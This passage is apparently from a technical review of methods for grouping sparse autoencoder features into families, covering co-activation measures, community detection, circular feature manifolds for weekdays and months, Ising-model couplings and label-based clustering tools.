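| Simple matching | (m₁₁ + m₀₀) / n | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Phi | (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(a(n − a)b(n − b)) | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |

Simple matching is useless for most SAE features because they fire rarely. It counts blocks in which neither feature fires as agreement, and rare features have so many of these blocks that related and unrelated pairs both score close to 1.

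Jaccard similarity is the number of blocks in which both features fire divided by the number in which at least one fires. Dice similarity equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity, so the two always rank pairs in the same order. A clustering algorithm that uses the values themselves can still give different groups. Both measures work well for rare features but badly for common ones.

The overlap coefficient is the fraction of the rarer feature's active blocks in which the other feature is also active, so it is good at finding nested pairs. If a narrow feature fires in 50 blocks and A is active in all of them, their overlap is 1, but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.25 and their phi about 0.50. But a feature active in 9,000 of the 10,000 blocks would have an overlap of about 0.9 with nearly every other feature, even if the two were unrelated.

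Phi is the only one of the five measures that corrects for chance. It is zero whenever two features fire together exactly as often as they would if they fired independently, however common or rare they are. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) points out that phi equals the Pearson correlation between the two features' columns of zeros and ones, which mark when each feature fires.

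Phi is still noisy when computed from too few windows. For two independent features that are not too rare, its value over n windows varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), which studies neurons instead of SAE features, measured correlations over 1,000 contexts and kept those stronger than 0.1 in either direction. That cutoff is about three standard deviations, so perhaps one unrelated pair in 600 would still pass by chance.

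Very rare features cause a worse problem. If two features each fire in 3 of 10,000 blocks and share one, their phi is 0.33. The chance of this is about 0.0009 for a given pair, but a dictionary with 5,000 such features has 12.5 million pairs, so around 11,000 of them would reach 0.33 by chance. The self-driving study avoided the problem by dropping features that fired in fewer than 0.5% of its 106,360 driving scenes, so every remaining feature had fired in more than 500. It also dropped one feature that fired in more than half of the scenes, which left 258 of 384 features. It then linked pairs whose phi passed a threshold and treated each connected group of three or more features as a cluster.

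### Two or three lobes

The best-known study of families based on co-activation is by Li and colleagues. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large public collection of web text, papers and code, through Gemma-2-2b. They took at most 1,024 tokens from each document and split them into blocks of 256. They recorded the activity of a layer 12 SAE that has about 16,000 features, of which an average of 41 are active per token. They then scored every pair of features with each of the five coefficients and ran spectral clustering on the scores. The clustering did not use the features' directions.

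With two clusters, the dictionary split into roughly equal halves, one active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English half split again. To see what each group specialized in, the researchers ran another 10,000 documents through the model and noted, for each block, which group had the largest share of its features firing. They tallied the results by type of text, using the Pile's record of which collection each document comes from. One group led on code and math documents, another on chat comments, parliamentary proceedings and other short text or dialogue, and the third on scientific papers.

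Li and colleagues call these groups lobes, by analogy with the brain, where neurons with similar functions tend to lie close together. The name implies that features in a lobe also point in similar directions, so the team tested this in two ways.

In one test, researchers clustered the same features a second time, by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They measured how well the two clusterings agreed using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical clusterings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. As a null model, they randomly shuffled the labels of the direction-based clusters and measured the agreement again. The true value was 954 standard deviations above the mean of the shuffled ones.

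For the other test, they trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, then tested it on the remaining 20%. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each lobe. The null model replaced the decoder directions with random ones of the same length. The classifier scored 74 standard deviations higher with the true directions than with the random ones. Phi gave the best match between lobes and directions on both tests, though all five coefficients found the code and math lobe.

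These numbers show that the relationship is not due to chance, but they don't measure its strength. Li and colleagues plot the effect sizes but don't state the values. From the plots, the adjusted mutual information appears to be about 0.06 and the balanced accuracy about 0.8. Guessing between two lobes would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

An agreement of 0.06 out of 1 can be 954 standard deviations from chance because there are so many features. If we shuffle two even splits of n items against each other, the mutual information between them has a standard deviation of about 1/(√2 n). For 16,384 features this is 0.000043, or 0.000062 after dividing by the maximum of ln 2. An agreement of 0.06 is about 960 times that, which is very close to the reported figure. With this many features, even an agreement of 0.001 would be 16 standard deviations from chance.

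If both methods split the dictionary evenly in two, an agreement of 0.06 means that they put about 64% of the features in matching halves, compared with 50% by chance. So the largest division by direction is mostly different from the largest division by joint firing. With more clusters, up to about a thousand, the plotted adjusted mutual information still stays below 0.3.

The classifier's result is more impressive than the clustering result, but the two are compatible. Clustering by cosine finds the most prominent division in the directions, which might be between features for particular words and features for broader contexts, as in GPT-2 Small. The classifier is given the lobe labels and fits the boundary that best separates the lobes. Its balanced accuracy of 0.8 means the directions contain a fair amount of information about the lobes, even if the lobes aren't the most prominent division.

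But a classifier could beat chance without anything like a brain lobe. Suppose the dictionary consisted of many small families scattered at random through the space, each made up of features with similar directions and a shared topic. The classifier could learn where the code families are and then classify held-out features correctly, because many of them would have members of the same family in the training set. Both null models remove all connection between direction and activity, so beating them doesn't show whether the dictionary has many small families or a few large regions.

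The journal version, *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025), includes a more local comparison. It calculates phi between each feature and its nearest neighbor by cosine similarity, more distant neighbors, and a random feature. Closer neighbors had higher phi, though less clearly at layer 0 than at layer 12. This comparison is probably more useful for building families, since it concerns features close enough to read together.

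Dividing 16,384 features into two or three lobes does little to help someone read the dictionary, since even with three lobes the average group has more than 5,000 features. The lobes also add little to the features' labels, which usually make clear whether a feature fires on code. They are interesting as a finding about how the dictionary is organized, and the journal version uses them to discuss whether single features are the right scale at which to study a network. It also states that the study does not explain why this structure forms.

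### Hundreds of communities

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, wanted much smaller groups. They were looking for behaviors that a language model might learn from a set of training examples, and feature splitting can scatter one such behavior across several features. Their SAE for a version of Llama-3.1-8B had about 65,000 features, with 128 active on each token. They recorded whether each feature fired anywhere in each sample of the SAE's training corpus, a mixture of the Pile and chat conversations.

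They scored pairs by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one feature fired tells you about the other. For features g and h,

MI(g, h) = Σ p(s, t) log [p(s, t) / (p(s)p(t))],

where s and t are each 0 or 1, p(s, t) is the share of samples with that combination for g and h, and p(s) and p(t) are the features' separate rates. If the features are independent, each ratio in the brackets is 1 and the sum is zero. A rare feature can never carry much information, so they divided the result by √(H_g H_h), where H is the entropy of each feature, the uncertainty about whether it fires. The score then runs from 0 to 1.

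In the earlier example with 120 shared blocks, the mutual information is 0.044 and the entropies are 0.098 and 0.078, so the normalized score is 0.50. With three shared blocks, the score is zero. Like phi, it corrects for chance, but it has no sign, so two common features that exclude each other also score highly.

Bhalla and colleagues then kept the top 1% of pairs as links in a weighted network. Because this cutoff is relative, it keeps the same number of links however weak they are, and in a dictionary with no real structure it would keep the strongest of the noise. It also keeps many links. If all 65,000 or so features were included, the network would have about 21 million links, or roughly 650 per feature. With that many links, treating every connected group as a family, as the self-driving study did, would probably put most of the dictionary in a single family.

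They therefore used Leiden community detection, an algorithm that looks for groups with more links inside them than one would expect. It usually does this by maximizing modularity:

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m),

where the sum runs over pairs in the same community. Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between features i and j, kᵢ is the total strength of all of feature i's links, and m is the total strength of all the links in the network. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the link strength we'd expect if each feature kept its total but connected at random.

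For example, in a network of 10,000 links that all have strength 1, two features with 50 and 40 links have an expected strength of 0.1 between them, so an actual link adds 0.9 to the sum. For two features with 100 and 150 links, the expected strength is 0.75, so a link adds only 0.25. Features that connect to nearly everything therefore have less influence on the communities.

Leiden begins with every feature in its own community. It moves features one at a time to whichever neighboring community raises the score most, until no move raises it further. It then splits any community that isn't well connected internally. Next, it treats each resulting piece as a single point and repeats the process on this smaller network. The user doesn't choose the number of communities in advance, although a resolution setting can make them larger or smaller.

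The result can depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the features. *No Clustering, No Routing* therefore ran Louvain, the older algorithm that Leiden improves on, 100 times with different random seeds and kept the partition with the highest modularity.

Bhalla and colleagues dropped communities with fewer than four features, which left 814 clusters, and used these to audit a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. The clusters average at most about 80 features each, and fewer if many features were left out. One cluster covers Judaism and Christianity, including scripture, doctrine, worship and religious practice. This is a topic rather than a grammatical pattern, as we'd expect when the window is a whole sample.

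A person could read 814 descriptions in a day or two, but not 65,000 labels, and each description gives far more detail than "code and math". But because the window is the whole sample, document length can affect the clusters. If the samples varied a lot in length, some features may be linked only because both tend to fire in long texts. Normalizing by entropy doesn't remove this effect.

The same paper uses a different method to group features by the prompts on which they fire. It summarizes each feature's activity on a prompt by its highest score or by the share of tokens on which it fires, and keeps features that are active in at least 200 prompts. It then samples 30,000 examples, standardizes each feature's values, compresses them to 128 dimensions with a singular value decomposition and runs k-means. The cosine between two features' standardized values, before compression, is essentially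 the correlation between their activities, so this is another way to cluster by co-activation. It avoids calculating a score for every pair of features, and it can use how strongly a feature fires as well as whether it fires.

### Families that meet on a single token

Clarke and colleagues used the shortest possible window, a single token. They studied SAEs of seven sizes, from 768 to 49,152 features, on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, as well as other layers and several SAEs on Gemma-2-2b. They scored each pair of features by Jaccard similarity and removed the weakest links, searching for a cutoff at which the largest connected group had no more than 200 features.

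This left most features on their own and the rest in small groups. The researchers also compared how many times each pair fired together with the count expected if the features were independent. The observed counts were more spread out, with many pairs firing together much less often than chance predicts and a smaller number more often.

Larger dictionaries had fewer and smaller groups. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small SAE may have to represent a red circle with separate "red" and "circle" features, while a larger one can have a single "red circle" feature. This fits Till's account, in which the sparsity penalty favors composite features. The drop in groups also means that token-level co-activation finds fewer families in large dictionaries, where people need them more.

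Longer windows should be less affected by this. The sparsity penalty applies to each token separately, so it discourages two features from firing on the same token but not from firing in the same document. A larger dictionary might therefore have few token-level families but many topic families, although none of these studies tested this directly.

The groups that do appear are often about grammar. One on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. It has a central feature for "one of" and others for "some of", "all of" and "one of" a stated number. When the "some of" and "all of" features fire together, the phrase tends to mean something in between, such as "many of" or "most of". It is closer to "many of" when the "some of" feature is stronger, and closer to "almost all of" when the "all of" feature is stronger.

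To find such patterns, Clarke and colleagues collected texts that activated a group and listed each text's scores on only the features in that group. They then plotted the results using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. The phrases in the "of" group form a continuum. The group as a whole therefore represents distinctions that don't seem to require separate features in the dictionary.

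Other groups appear to reflect ambiguity. One in GPT-2 Small covers uses of "how" for degree ("how difficult this issue is"), manner ("how doctors can ethically"), and questions about someone's condition. Clear cases mostly activate the features for one use, but a phrase such as "how I train you", which could be part of a question or a statement, activates several. A group in Gemma-2-2b similarly separates possessive apostrophes for named people and groups from those for generic people, such as "plaintiffs", and for objects. The researchers wondered whether joint firing could measure the model's uncertainty about meaning, but these examples don't establish that, because the model might equally be representing a use that falls between the others.

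The clearest case for reading a family together comes from layer 0 of GPT-2 Small. One group has a feature for each day of the week and an eighth feature, the hub, connected to them. Reading the hub alongside the others shows that it fires on the name of any day when the token has no space before it. "Friday" with a space activates only the Friday feature, while "Friday" without one activates both that feature and the hub about equally. The hub's strongest examples are mostly Tuesdays, so a label based on those alone would make it look like a second "Tuesday" feature.

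In a comment on the LessWrong post *Broken Latents*, Clarke describes the hub as a parent and the day features as its children, and suggests that such relations drive much of the co-activation. When a parent and child are active together, each has roughly half its strength. The Monday and Tuesday features almost never fire on the same token, but both are linked to the hub, so linking pairs and taking connected groups can succeed where comparing all members with each other would fail.

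Most of the groups were less tidy than these. The researchers found their examples by browsing, and in Gemma-2-2b they looked only at groups of five to seven features. They report that Gemma's groups were generally harder to interpret than GPT-2's. They also found that they could interpret most features well enough individually, even within a group, so the hub is an exception.

Groups can also lack obvious members. A group in Gemma-2-2b fires on the number words from "two" to "ten" but not on "one". To check whether their method had missed a feature, Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations, to detect number words from "one" to "ten". The SAE feature closest to the probe's direction fires most strongly on "one" but rarely fires with the other number features. Similarly, a group for months of the year in GPT-2 Small has no feature for May.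 The dictionary has a May feature, but it isn't grouped with any other feature, so anyone browsing only the families would never see it.

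## Families that jointly encode one quantity

GPT-2 Small's weekday features together represent the order of the days as a cycle, with Sunday followed by Monday. This order lies in the directions of the whole group, so nobody can find it by studying the features one at a time. A list of the features' labels would show only that the model recognizes Monday, Tuesday and so on.

### Why one quantity can take many features

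A model could represent temperature along a single direction, with hotter weather further along it. Days of the week don't fit on a line, because Monday and Sunday would end up at opposite ends. They do fit on a circle, but a circle takes up two dimensions. If we number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, day j sits at

(cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)).

Neither coordinate means much alone. The first is the same for Tuesday and Sunday.

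An SAE must reconstruct points on this circle from features that each have one direction and a nonnegative score. Four features pointing north, east, south and west in the plane could reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at a time. But the sparsity penalty favors a dedicated northeast feature, for the same reason that it favors Till's composites. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding an in-between direction lowers the minimum of the classic objective, even when the dictionary can already reconstruct every point.

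They also give a lower bound on the number of features N that a quantity needs when only a few of them may fire at once:

N ≥ C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

Here d is the number of dimensions the quantity occupies, k is the number of features that may fire for it (fewer than d), t is the length of its contribution to the activation, ε is the largest error we accept, and C is a constant. For a circle with one feature firing at a time, the exponent is 1. Keeping the error within 10% of the radius takes 32 evenly spaced features, and keeping it within 1% takes 315. For a quantity that occupies three dimensions, the exponent is 2, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many features.

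Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, trained small SAEs on points from a single circle. With two features, both had to fire on every point, but with ten, the features spread out around the circle and only some fired on each point. Because a circle is rotationally symmetric, the ten directions had no natural placement. Labels for such features would describe arcs whose boundaries depend partly on chance in training.

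Real dictionaries similarly spread a quantity across many features. In an SAE for Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi picked out 77 features that respond to month names. The 12 that contribute most to the representation of months account for only 28% of the set's activation on those names.

### Circles for days, months and years

In 2024, Engels and colleagues developed a way to search a dictionary for quantities like these. They first had to define what makes a quantity multi-dimensional, since any two features together occupy two dimensions. They call a group of dimensions reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that either vary independently or never appear together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so they would count as two quantities. A set of dog breeds with one direction per breed is also reducible, because a dog normally has only one breed. If no rotation produces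 either split, the quantity is irreducible.

Real data is never exactly separable or exactly a mixture, so two indices measure how close a two-dimensional cloud of points comes to each. The separability index is the lowest estimated mutual information between the two axes across 1,000 rotations of the cloud. A low value means that some rotation makes the axes nearly independent. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that falls within a narrow band across the cloud. A large share suggests that one part of the supposed quantity is usually switched off. A ring has a high separability index because its coordinates depend on each other at every angle, and a low mixture index because no narrow band contains most of its points.

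The search begins with ordinary clustering of decoder directions. For each cluster, the team ran the SAE on real activations and rebuilt them using only the cluster's features, skipping tokens on which none of those features fired. They then used principal component analysis to plot the rebuilt points in two dimensions and calculated the two scores.

Researchers sorted about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 Small into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 of the clusters by hand. Three contained clear circles, for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century, each in the right order. The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components, because the first measures how strongly the group fires. When the researchers ranked all 1,000 clusters by a combination of two scores, weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th, but a different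 way of combining the scores put months 105th. The scores therefore narrow the search considerably, but someone still has to look at the plots.

The Mistral-7B dictionary had 65,536 features, too many for the team to run spectral clustering on. Instead, they linked each feature to its two nearest neighbors, dropped links with a cosine below 0.5, and took the connected groups as clusters, which gave about 2,700. They inspected about 2,000 of these and again found circles for weekdays and months, this time with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January. They found no other clearly irreducible quantities, and didn't know whether this was because few exist, most have more than two dimensions, or the clustering missed them.

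The weekday circle affects what the model predicts. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral-7B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", which it completed correctly in 31 of 49 cases. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer toward the new day almost as much as replacing the entire layer's activation did. A circle fitted in the SAE cluster's plane worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the activations. At layer 8, the gap between the old answer's score and the new one's was −2.01 with the SAE circle and −2.58 with the directly fitted one, where lower means a stronger effect. The SAE circle also carried over better to other layers. On layer 6, it still reached −2.32, while the directly fitted circle from layer 8 had almost no effect.

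### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) revisit the question with more quantities and newer SAEs in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They use "manifold" for any curved, low-dimensional shape that activations seem to lie on, and say that the word is partly convention and partly hope. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, they found a circle for weekdays, a helix for years, lines for age and temperature, and a bowl-like surface for colors. Moving an activation along one of these shapes changed the model's predictions smoothly, for example from "cold" toward "hot".

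They describe several ways a dictionary could represent such a shape. In capture, a small fixed set of features, no more than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, reconstructs every point on it. Tiling, in which different features cover different stretches of the shape, has two forms. In shattering, the stretches barely overlap, so the active feature switches as the value changes. In dilution, several partly redundant features cover each stretch, and the active set changes gradually.

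| | Size of the group | Active for any one value | Relations within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the number of dimensions | The whole group | Features fire together |
| Shattering | Much larger | One or a few features | Features exclude each other |
| Dilution | Much larger | An overlapping subset | Some pairs fire together, others exclude each other |

Both of the usual similarity measures can miss these groups. Suppose seven weekday features point to evenly spaced positions on a circle. Neighboring days have a cosine of 0.62, days two apart have −0.22, and days three apart have −0.90. Only a method that links neighbors into a chain would keep this family together, which is probably part of why Engels and colleagues found the weekdays. If the features instead capture the circle by spanning its plane, their directions may be at right angles, and then chaining fails too.

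Grouping features by joint firing works well for capture and badly for shattering. Measures of positive co-activation put features that exclude each other, such as Monday and Tuesday, as far apart as two features can be. A correlation such as phi is negative for such features, but only slightly if both are rare. If two features each fire on 10,000 of a million tokens, we would expect them to share 100 tokens by chance. If they share only one, phi is −0.01, which is too close to zero to detect with any sensible threshold.

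### Finding groups with an Ising model

Bhalla and colleagues therefore use a model from physics, the Ising model, which describes how many two-state units influence one another in pairs. They set sᵢ to +1 on tokens where feature i fires and −1 elsewhere. The model gives each pattern of firing s a probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of features and the second over single features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to fire together once we know what all the others are doing, and negative if they tend to exclude each other.

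With only two features, the coupling has a simple formula in terms of the four counts that go into phi:

J = ¼ log(m₁₁m₀₀ / m₁₀m₀₁)

J is −1.16 for the two features that share one token instead of 100, and 1.55 for the earlier pair that fired together in 120 blocks when chance predicted 3. The coupling depends on the ratio of observed to expected counts, so exclusion between rare features stands out almost as clearly as joint firing.

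In a full dictionary, the couplings also leave out indirect links. Features for "goal" and "referee" may be correlated only because each fires alongside a soccer feature. The model can fit this correlation with two strong couplings to the soccer feature and a coupling near zero between the other two.

Fitting the model exactly would require summing over every possible firing pattern, so the team uses an approximation called pseudo-likelihood, which predicts each feature from all the others. The log-odds that feature i fires are 2(hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼsⱼ), as in logistic regression, and a penalty keeps weak couplings small. The team then runs Louvain community detection on the absolute values |Jᵢⱼ|, so strong exclusion counts toward grouping two features as much as strong attraction does. They also check whether a few principal components explain most of the variation in each community's scores, as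 they should if the group represents a low-dimensional shape.

The theory behind the couplings assumes that every pattern of firing can occur. A TopK SAE breaks this assumption because it keeps exactly k features active on each token, so the couplings are only approximate for TopK SAEs.

A more serious difficulty is that features from different families can also exclude each other. Features for "Monday" and "banana" never fire on the same token, because a token can't be both words. In text, the couplings could therefore link unrelated features.

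### Results on synthetic data and on Llama

The team first tested the method on data with a known answer. They built 48 shapes of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, and placed them at random angles in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million such points, allowing 3 to 25 features to be active at once.

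Capture was best with about four active features and got worse with fewer or more. With more, the SAEs moved into dilution. The coupling matrix divided most cleanly into blocks matching the true shapes when about 8 to 16 features were active. This range makes sense because the eight types occupy 2.6 dimensions on average, so capturing four shapes at once should take about ten or eleven features. It is less clear why capture peaked at about four. Rebuilding the data from one recovered group at a time reproduced the original shapes.

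The test favors the method because the shapes occur independently, so strong couplings can arise only within a shape or from the SAE's own limits. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) used a harder version, with 128 lines and curved shapes that could also be correlated. It measured the share of each shape's variance (R²) that the best-matching unit recovered. Single SAE features scored 0.36. Grouping features by partial correlation, which removes indirect links much as Ising couplings do, raised this to 0.65. When some shapes tended to occur together, as real concepts often do, the score fell to 0.59, and a second grouping method's score fell from 0.60 to 0.41. Jerpelea and Ananthram had also tried correlations and Ising-style couplings on SAEs for real vision models, "without great success".

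For Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs, each with about 33,000 or 66,000 features, and analyzed the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations. None of the designs captured the shapes compactly. Reconstructions kept improving as the team added features well beyond the number of dimensions a shape occupies, which is the sign of dilution. On the years helix, some features fired on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade. A label for either kind alone would miss that both help encode one quantity.

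The team compared five measures on colors, days and temperature, using only the three strongest features for each quantity. Two firing statistics, Ising couplings and the conditional probability of firing together, did best, while decoder cosine and ordinary correlation failed. Nine features are thin evidence. The comparison also doesn't show that negative couplings help, because the conditional probability did about as well as the Ising couplings. The nine features probably overlap, as they would under dilution, instead of excluding each other.

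The full procedure, run on a dictionary of 32,768 features with an average of 64 active per token, found groups for temperature, colors and political bias without being given those topics. It also found an unexpected group, which tracks how uncertain or imprecise a measurement is in scientific writing. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to browse a dictionary, but the examples don't show what share of the groups make sense.

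Bhalla and colleagues call grouping features after training "a workaround, not a solution". They say it is unreliable because many features have mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to parts of several quantities or to scattered parts of one. Such a feature has couplings to more than one group, which blurs the boundary between them. Dilution makes grouping even less reliable because its mixture of positive and negative couplings doesn't produce clean communities. The team says most trained SAEs are in this diluted state.

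### Clustering by subspace and the search for beliefs

K-subspace clustering looks for features that share a plane or other low-dimensional subspace, whatever the angles between them. It minimizes

Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − P_c(i) dᵢ‖²,

where c(i) is the cluster of feature i and P_c(i) projects a vector onto that cluster's subspace. The algorithm works like k-means, except that each decoder direction goes to the subspace that leaves the smallest remainder instead of to the nearest center. Features pointing north, east and south in one plane have cosines of 0 and −1 with each other, but they leave no remainder and can form one cluster. The method ignores firing, however, so features may share a plane without having anything to do with each other.

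*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* searches for families of features that jointly encode how likely each of several hidden states is. Small transformers trained on sequences from a process with hidden states learn to represent these probabilities. When there are three states, the possible probabilities form a triangle, with certainty at the corners and mixed beliefs inside. A large language model might track something similar about ordinary text, such as whether a passage is in the first, second or third person.

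The search covered 16,384 features on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The starting subspaces came from a matrix decomposition that picks directions as spread out as possible. One run divided the features into 512 clusters and another into 768. For each cluster that spanned at least three dimensions, the researcher rebuilt the activations from that cluster alone and fitted a neural network that places every point within a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Only 13 of the 1,280 clusters, containing between 4 and 26 features each, fitted well enough to test further. As a null model, the researcher sorted the features at random into groups of the same sizes, and three of these random groups passed the same screening.

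A triangle can appear even if the model has no mixed beliefs, because features that each cover one region will also spread out over a plane. The main test was therefore whether a point's position in the triangle predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the cluster. Five of the 13 clusters passed near the corners or in the interior, and two of these passed in both. None of the three random clusters passed.

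The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because if five of the 16 clusters pass, a random choice of three would include none of them about 29% of the time. The screening result, 13 against 3, is better evidence that the real clusters have some structure. A position in a triangle could also beat any single feature just by combining information from several. The paper raises this possibility for the cluster with the strongest result, whose 26 features have no clear common theme.

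Steering, in which the researcher pushed activations toward a chosen corner and checked the resulting text, separated the real clusters from the random ones even less. The random clusters scored between 0.15 and 0.36, and most real clusters fell in the same range. Only one cluster both passed the prediction test and had a positive steering score, and its score of 0.42 was the highest of all. Its six features seem to track grammatical person, but nothing in their individual labels suggests this. The feature that dominates the third-person corner has a label about programming concepts, and the one that dominates the first-person corner has a label about charitable donations. Either the features make sense only as a family, or the interpretation of the triangle is wrong. The second explanation is quite possible, because the cluster failed the prediction test in the triangle's interior, where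 mixed beliefs should matter most. The paper describes its findings as preliminary and says confirming them would require text in which the hidden state is known.

### Learning the groups during training

An alternative to grouping features afterwards is to train the dictionary in groups from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, replace single directions with blocks of several directions. In two of their three designs, only the few blocks with the largest total activity stay on, and sparsity applies to the number of active blocks, so a block that uses all its directions still counts as one. On synthetic shapes, the matching block recovered between 93% and 97% of a shape's variance, compared with about 53% for the best-matching feature of a standard SAE. Most of their work on real models concerns vision. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With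 Bilinear Autoencoders*, use features that are quadratic in the activations, and found a circle for the first digits of years from the trained weights alone.

In Jerpelea and Ananthram's tests, blocks recovered 77% of the variance whether or not the shapes were correlated. Some shapes still split, almost always across exactly two blocks. A new selection rule that stops overlapping blocks from firing together raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

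Dalili and Mahdavi trained a similar design on GPT-2 Small, with six directions per group. A simple classifier using one group's scores identified which weekday, month, color or other family member was present with 86% accuracy, compared with 69% when it used up to six features from the best ordinary SAE. But groups were harder to describe than single features. A language model wrote a description of each group or feature and used it to predict where that group or feature would fire. Its predictions were right 83% of the time for groups and 86% to 88% of the time for single features. The researchers suggest that it is hard to cover several related values in one description.

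## Grouping features by their text descriptions

Language models can help form families as well as describe them. Usually, a language model first writes a label for every feature. A text-embedding model then turns each label into a vector, so that labels with similar meanings get similar vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups the vectors.

The similarity between two features is the cosine between their label vectors, so it measures how alike their descriptions are. The calculation doesn't use decoder directions, and activations affect it only indirectly, by determining which texts the labeling model is given.

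Grouping features by their labels can bring together related features that co-occurrence and decoder directions would separate. Features for Monday and Thursday seldom fire on the same token, and their directions have a strongly negative cosine if they lie on opposite sides of a circle, but both labels should mention days of the week. Labels also allow comparisons between features from different models, whose decoder directions belong to different spaces. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses label embeddings for search, picking out the features whose labels are closest to a given phrase.

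### Concept Explorer

In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) present Concept Explorer, an interactive tool for browsing features by their labels. They tried it on an SAE with 36,864 features, trained on layer 27 of the small open model SmolLM2. They ran 1.7 million sentences through the model and kept the 16 contexts that activated each feature most strongly, marking the activating token with double angle brackets. From these contexts, GPT5-mini wrote a short description of each feature, beginning "This neuron captures". They then used the embedding model nomic-embed-text-v1.5 to turn the descriptions into vectors.

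A single map of 36,864 points would be cluttered, so the tool uses a hierarchical version of UMAP that Marcílio-Jr, Eler and colleagues introduced in *HUMAP* (2021). HUMAP links each feature to its k nearest neighbors. The link from feature i to feature j has strength

pᵢⱼ = exp(−(d(i, j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ),

where d(i, j) is the distance between their label vectors and ρᵢ is the distance from i to its closest neighbor. The closest link therefore always has strength 1. The algorithm adjusts σᵢ until the strengths add up to log₂ k. With 15 neighbors, each feature's links add up to about 3.9, whether its label is one of a crowd or unlike any other.

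HUMAP then takes random walks through this network, moving from each feature to a neighbor with probability proportional to the strength of the link. The features that the walks visit most often become landmarks, and only landmarks appear on the next level up. Landmarks tend to have labels that resemble many others. A feature with an unusual label is unlikely to become one, so users may have to go down a level to find it.

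Each landmark has a region of influence, the set of features on the level below that the random walks associate with it. To arrange the landmarks, HUMAP compares their neighborhoods in the network. If R is a matrix with one column per landmark, recording which features belong to its neighborhood, the distance between landmarks u and v is

1 − (RᵀR)ᵤᵥ / max(RᵀR).

If the entries of R are zeros and ones, (RᵀR)ᵤᵥ is the number of features shared by the neighborhoods of landmarks u and v. Suppose the largest number in RᵀR is 120. Two landmarks whose neighborhoods share 30 features are then at distance 0.75. Two landmarks with identical neighborhoods of 10 features are farther apart, at distance 0.92. Small families may therefore look more isolated than they are, although the kernel's adjustment for local distances should correct some of this.

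Repeating these steps produces further levels. When a user selects some landmarks, the tool draws a new map of the features in those landmarks' regions. HUMAP keeps existing points close to their earlier positions, so the layout stays recognizable as the user moves down the levels.

In the SmolLM2 map, Marcílio-Jr and Eler found a group of punctuation features. It included one for sentence-ending periods, one for sentence boundaries more generally, and a rarer one for dashes and list markers. Elsewhere in the map, a single landmark had 20 features in its region. Drawing these features on the level below separated programming tokens and decorative symbols from placeholder markers and from list separators. The researchers named the categories by hand.

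The tool treats isolated points and small regions of influence as signs of a rare concept, where "rare" means that few features have similar labels. A feature could fire on a common word and still look rare because GPT5-mini described it oddly.

This use case is the only evidence for Concept Explorer. Marcílio-Jr and Eler did not run a user study, compare the tool with a plain list of features, or count how many of the groups made sense. The labels can also reveal little about how features within a group differ. In the punctuation family, at least four of the 17 published labels describe little more than firing on the period at the end of a sentence. These features could be near-duplicates, or they could fire on periods in different contexts, as Bricken and colleagues described.

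### Wrong and generic labels

A labeling error can create a spurious family. Marcílio-Jr and Eler list 21 features in a category called "Markers", and 16 of the labels describe features that fire on text in double angle brackets, which the labeling prompt used to mark the activating token. One label describes brackets around the periods in domain names, so that feature probably fires on the periods themselves. Another describes a feature that responds to any bracketed token, whatever the token means.

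GPT5-mini seems to have mistaken the prompt's formatting for part of the text. Some web pages contain such brackets, so a few of the labels could be right, but probably not all 16. The paper doesn't mention the problem and presents placeholder markers as a group the tool discovered. Better clustering of the label vectors wouldn't help, because labels that contain the same mistake really are similar. Checking whether the features also had similar decoder directions might have raised suspicion, but Concept Explorer doesn't use directions.

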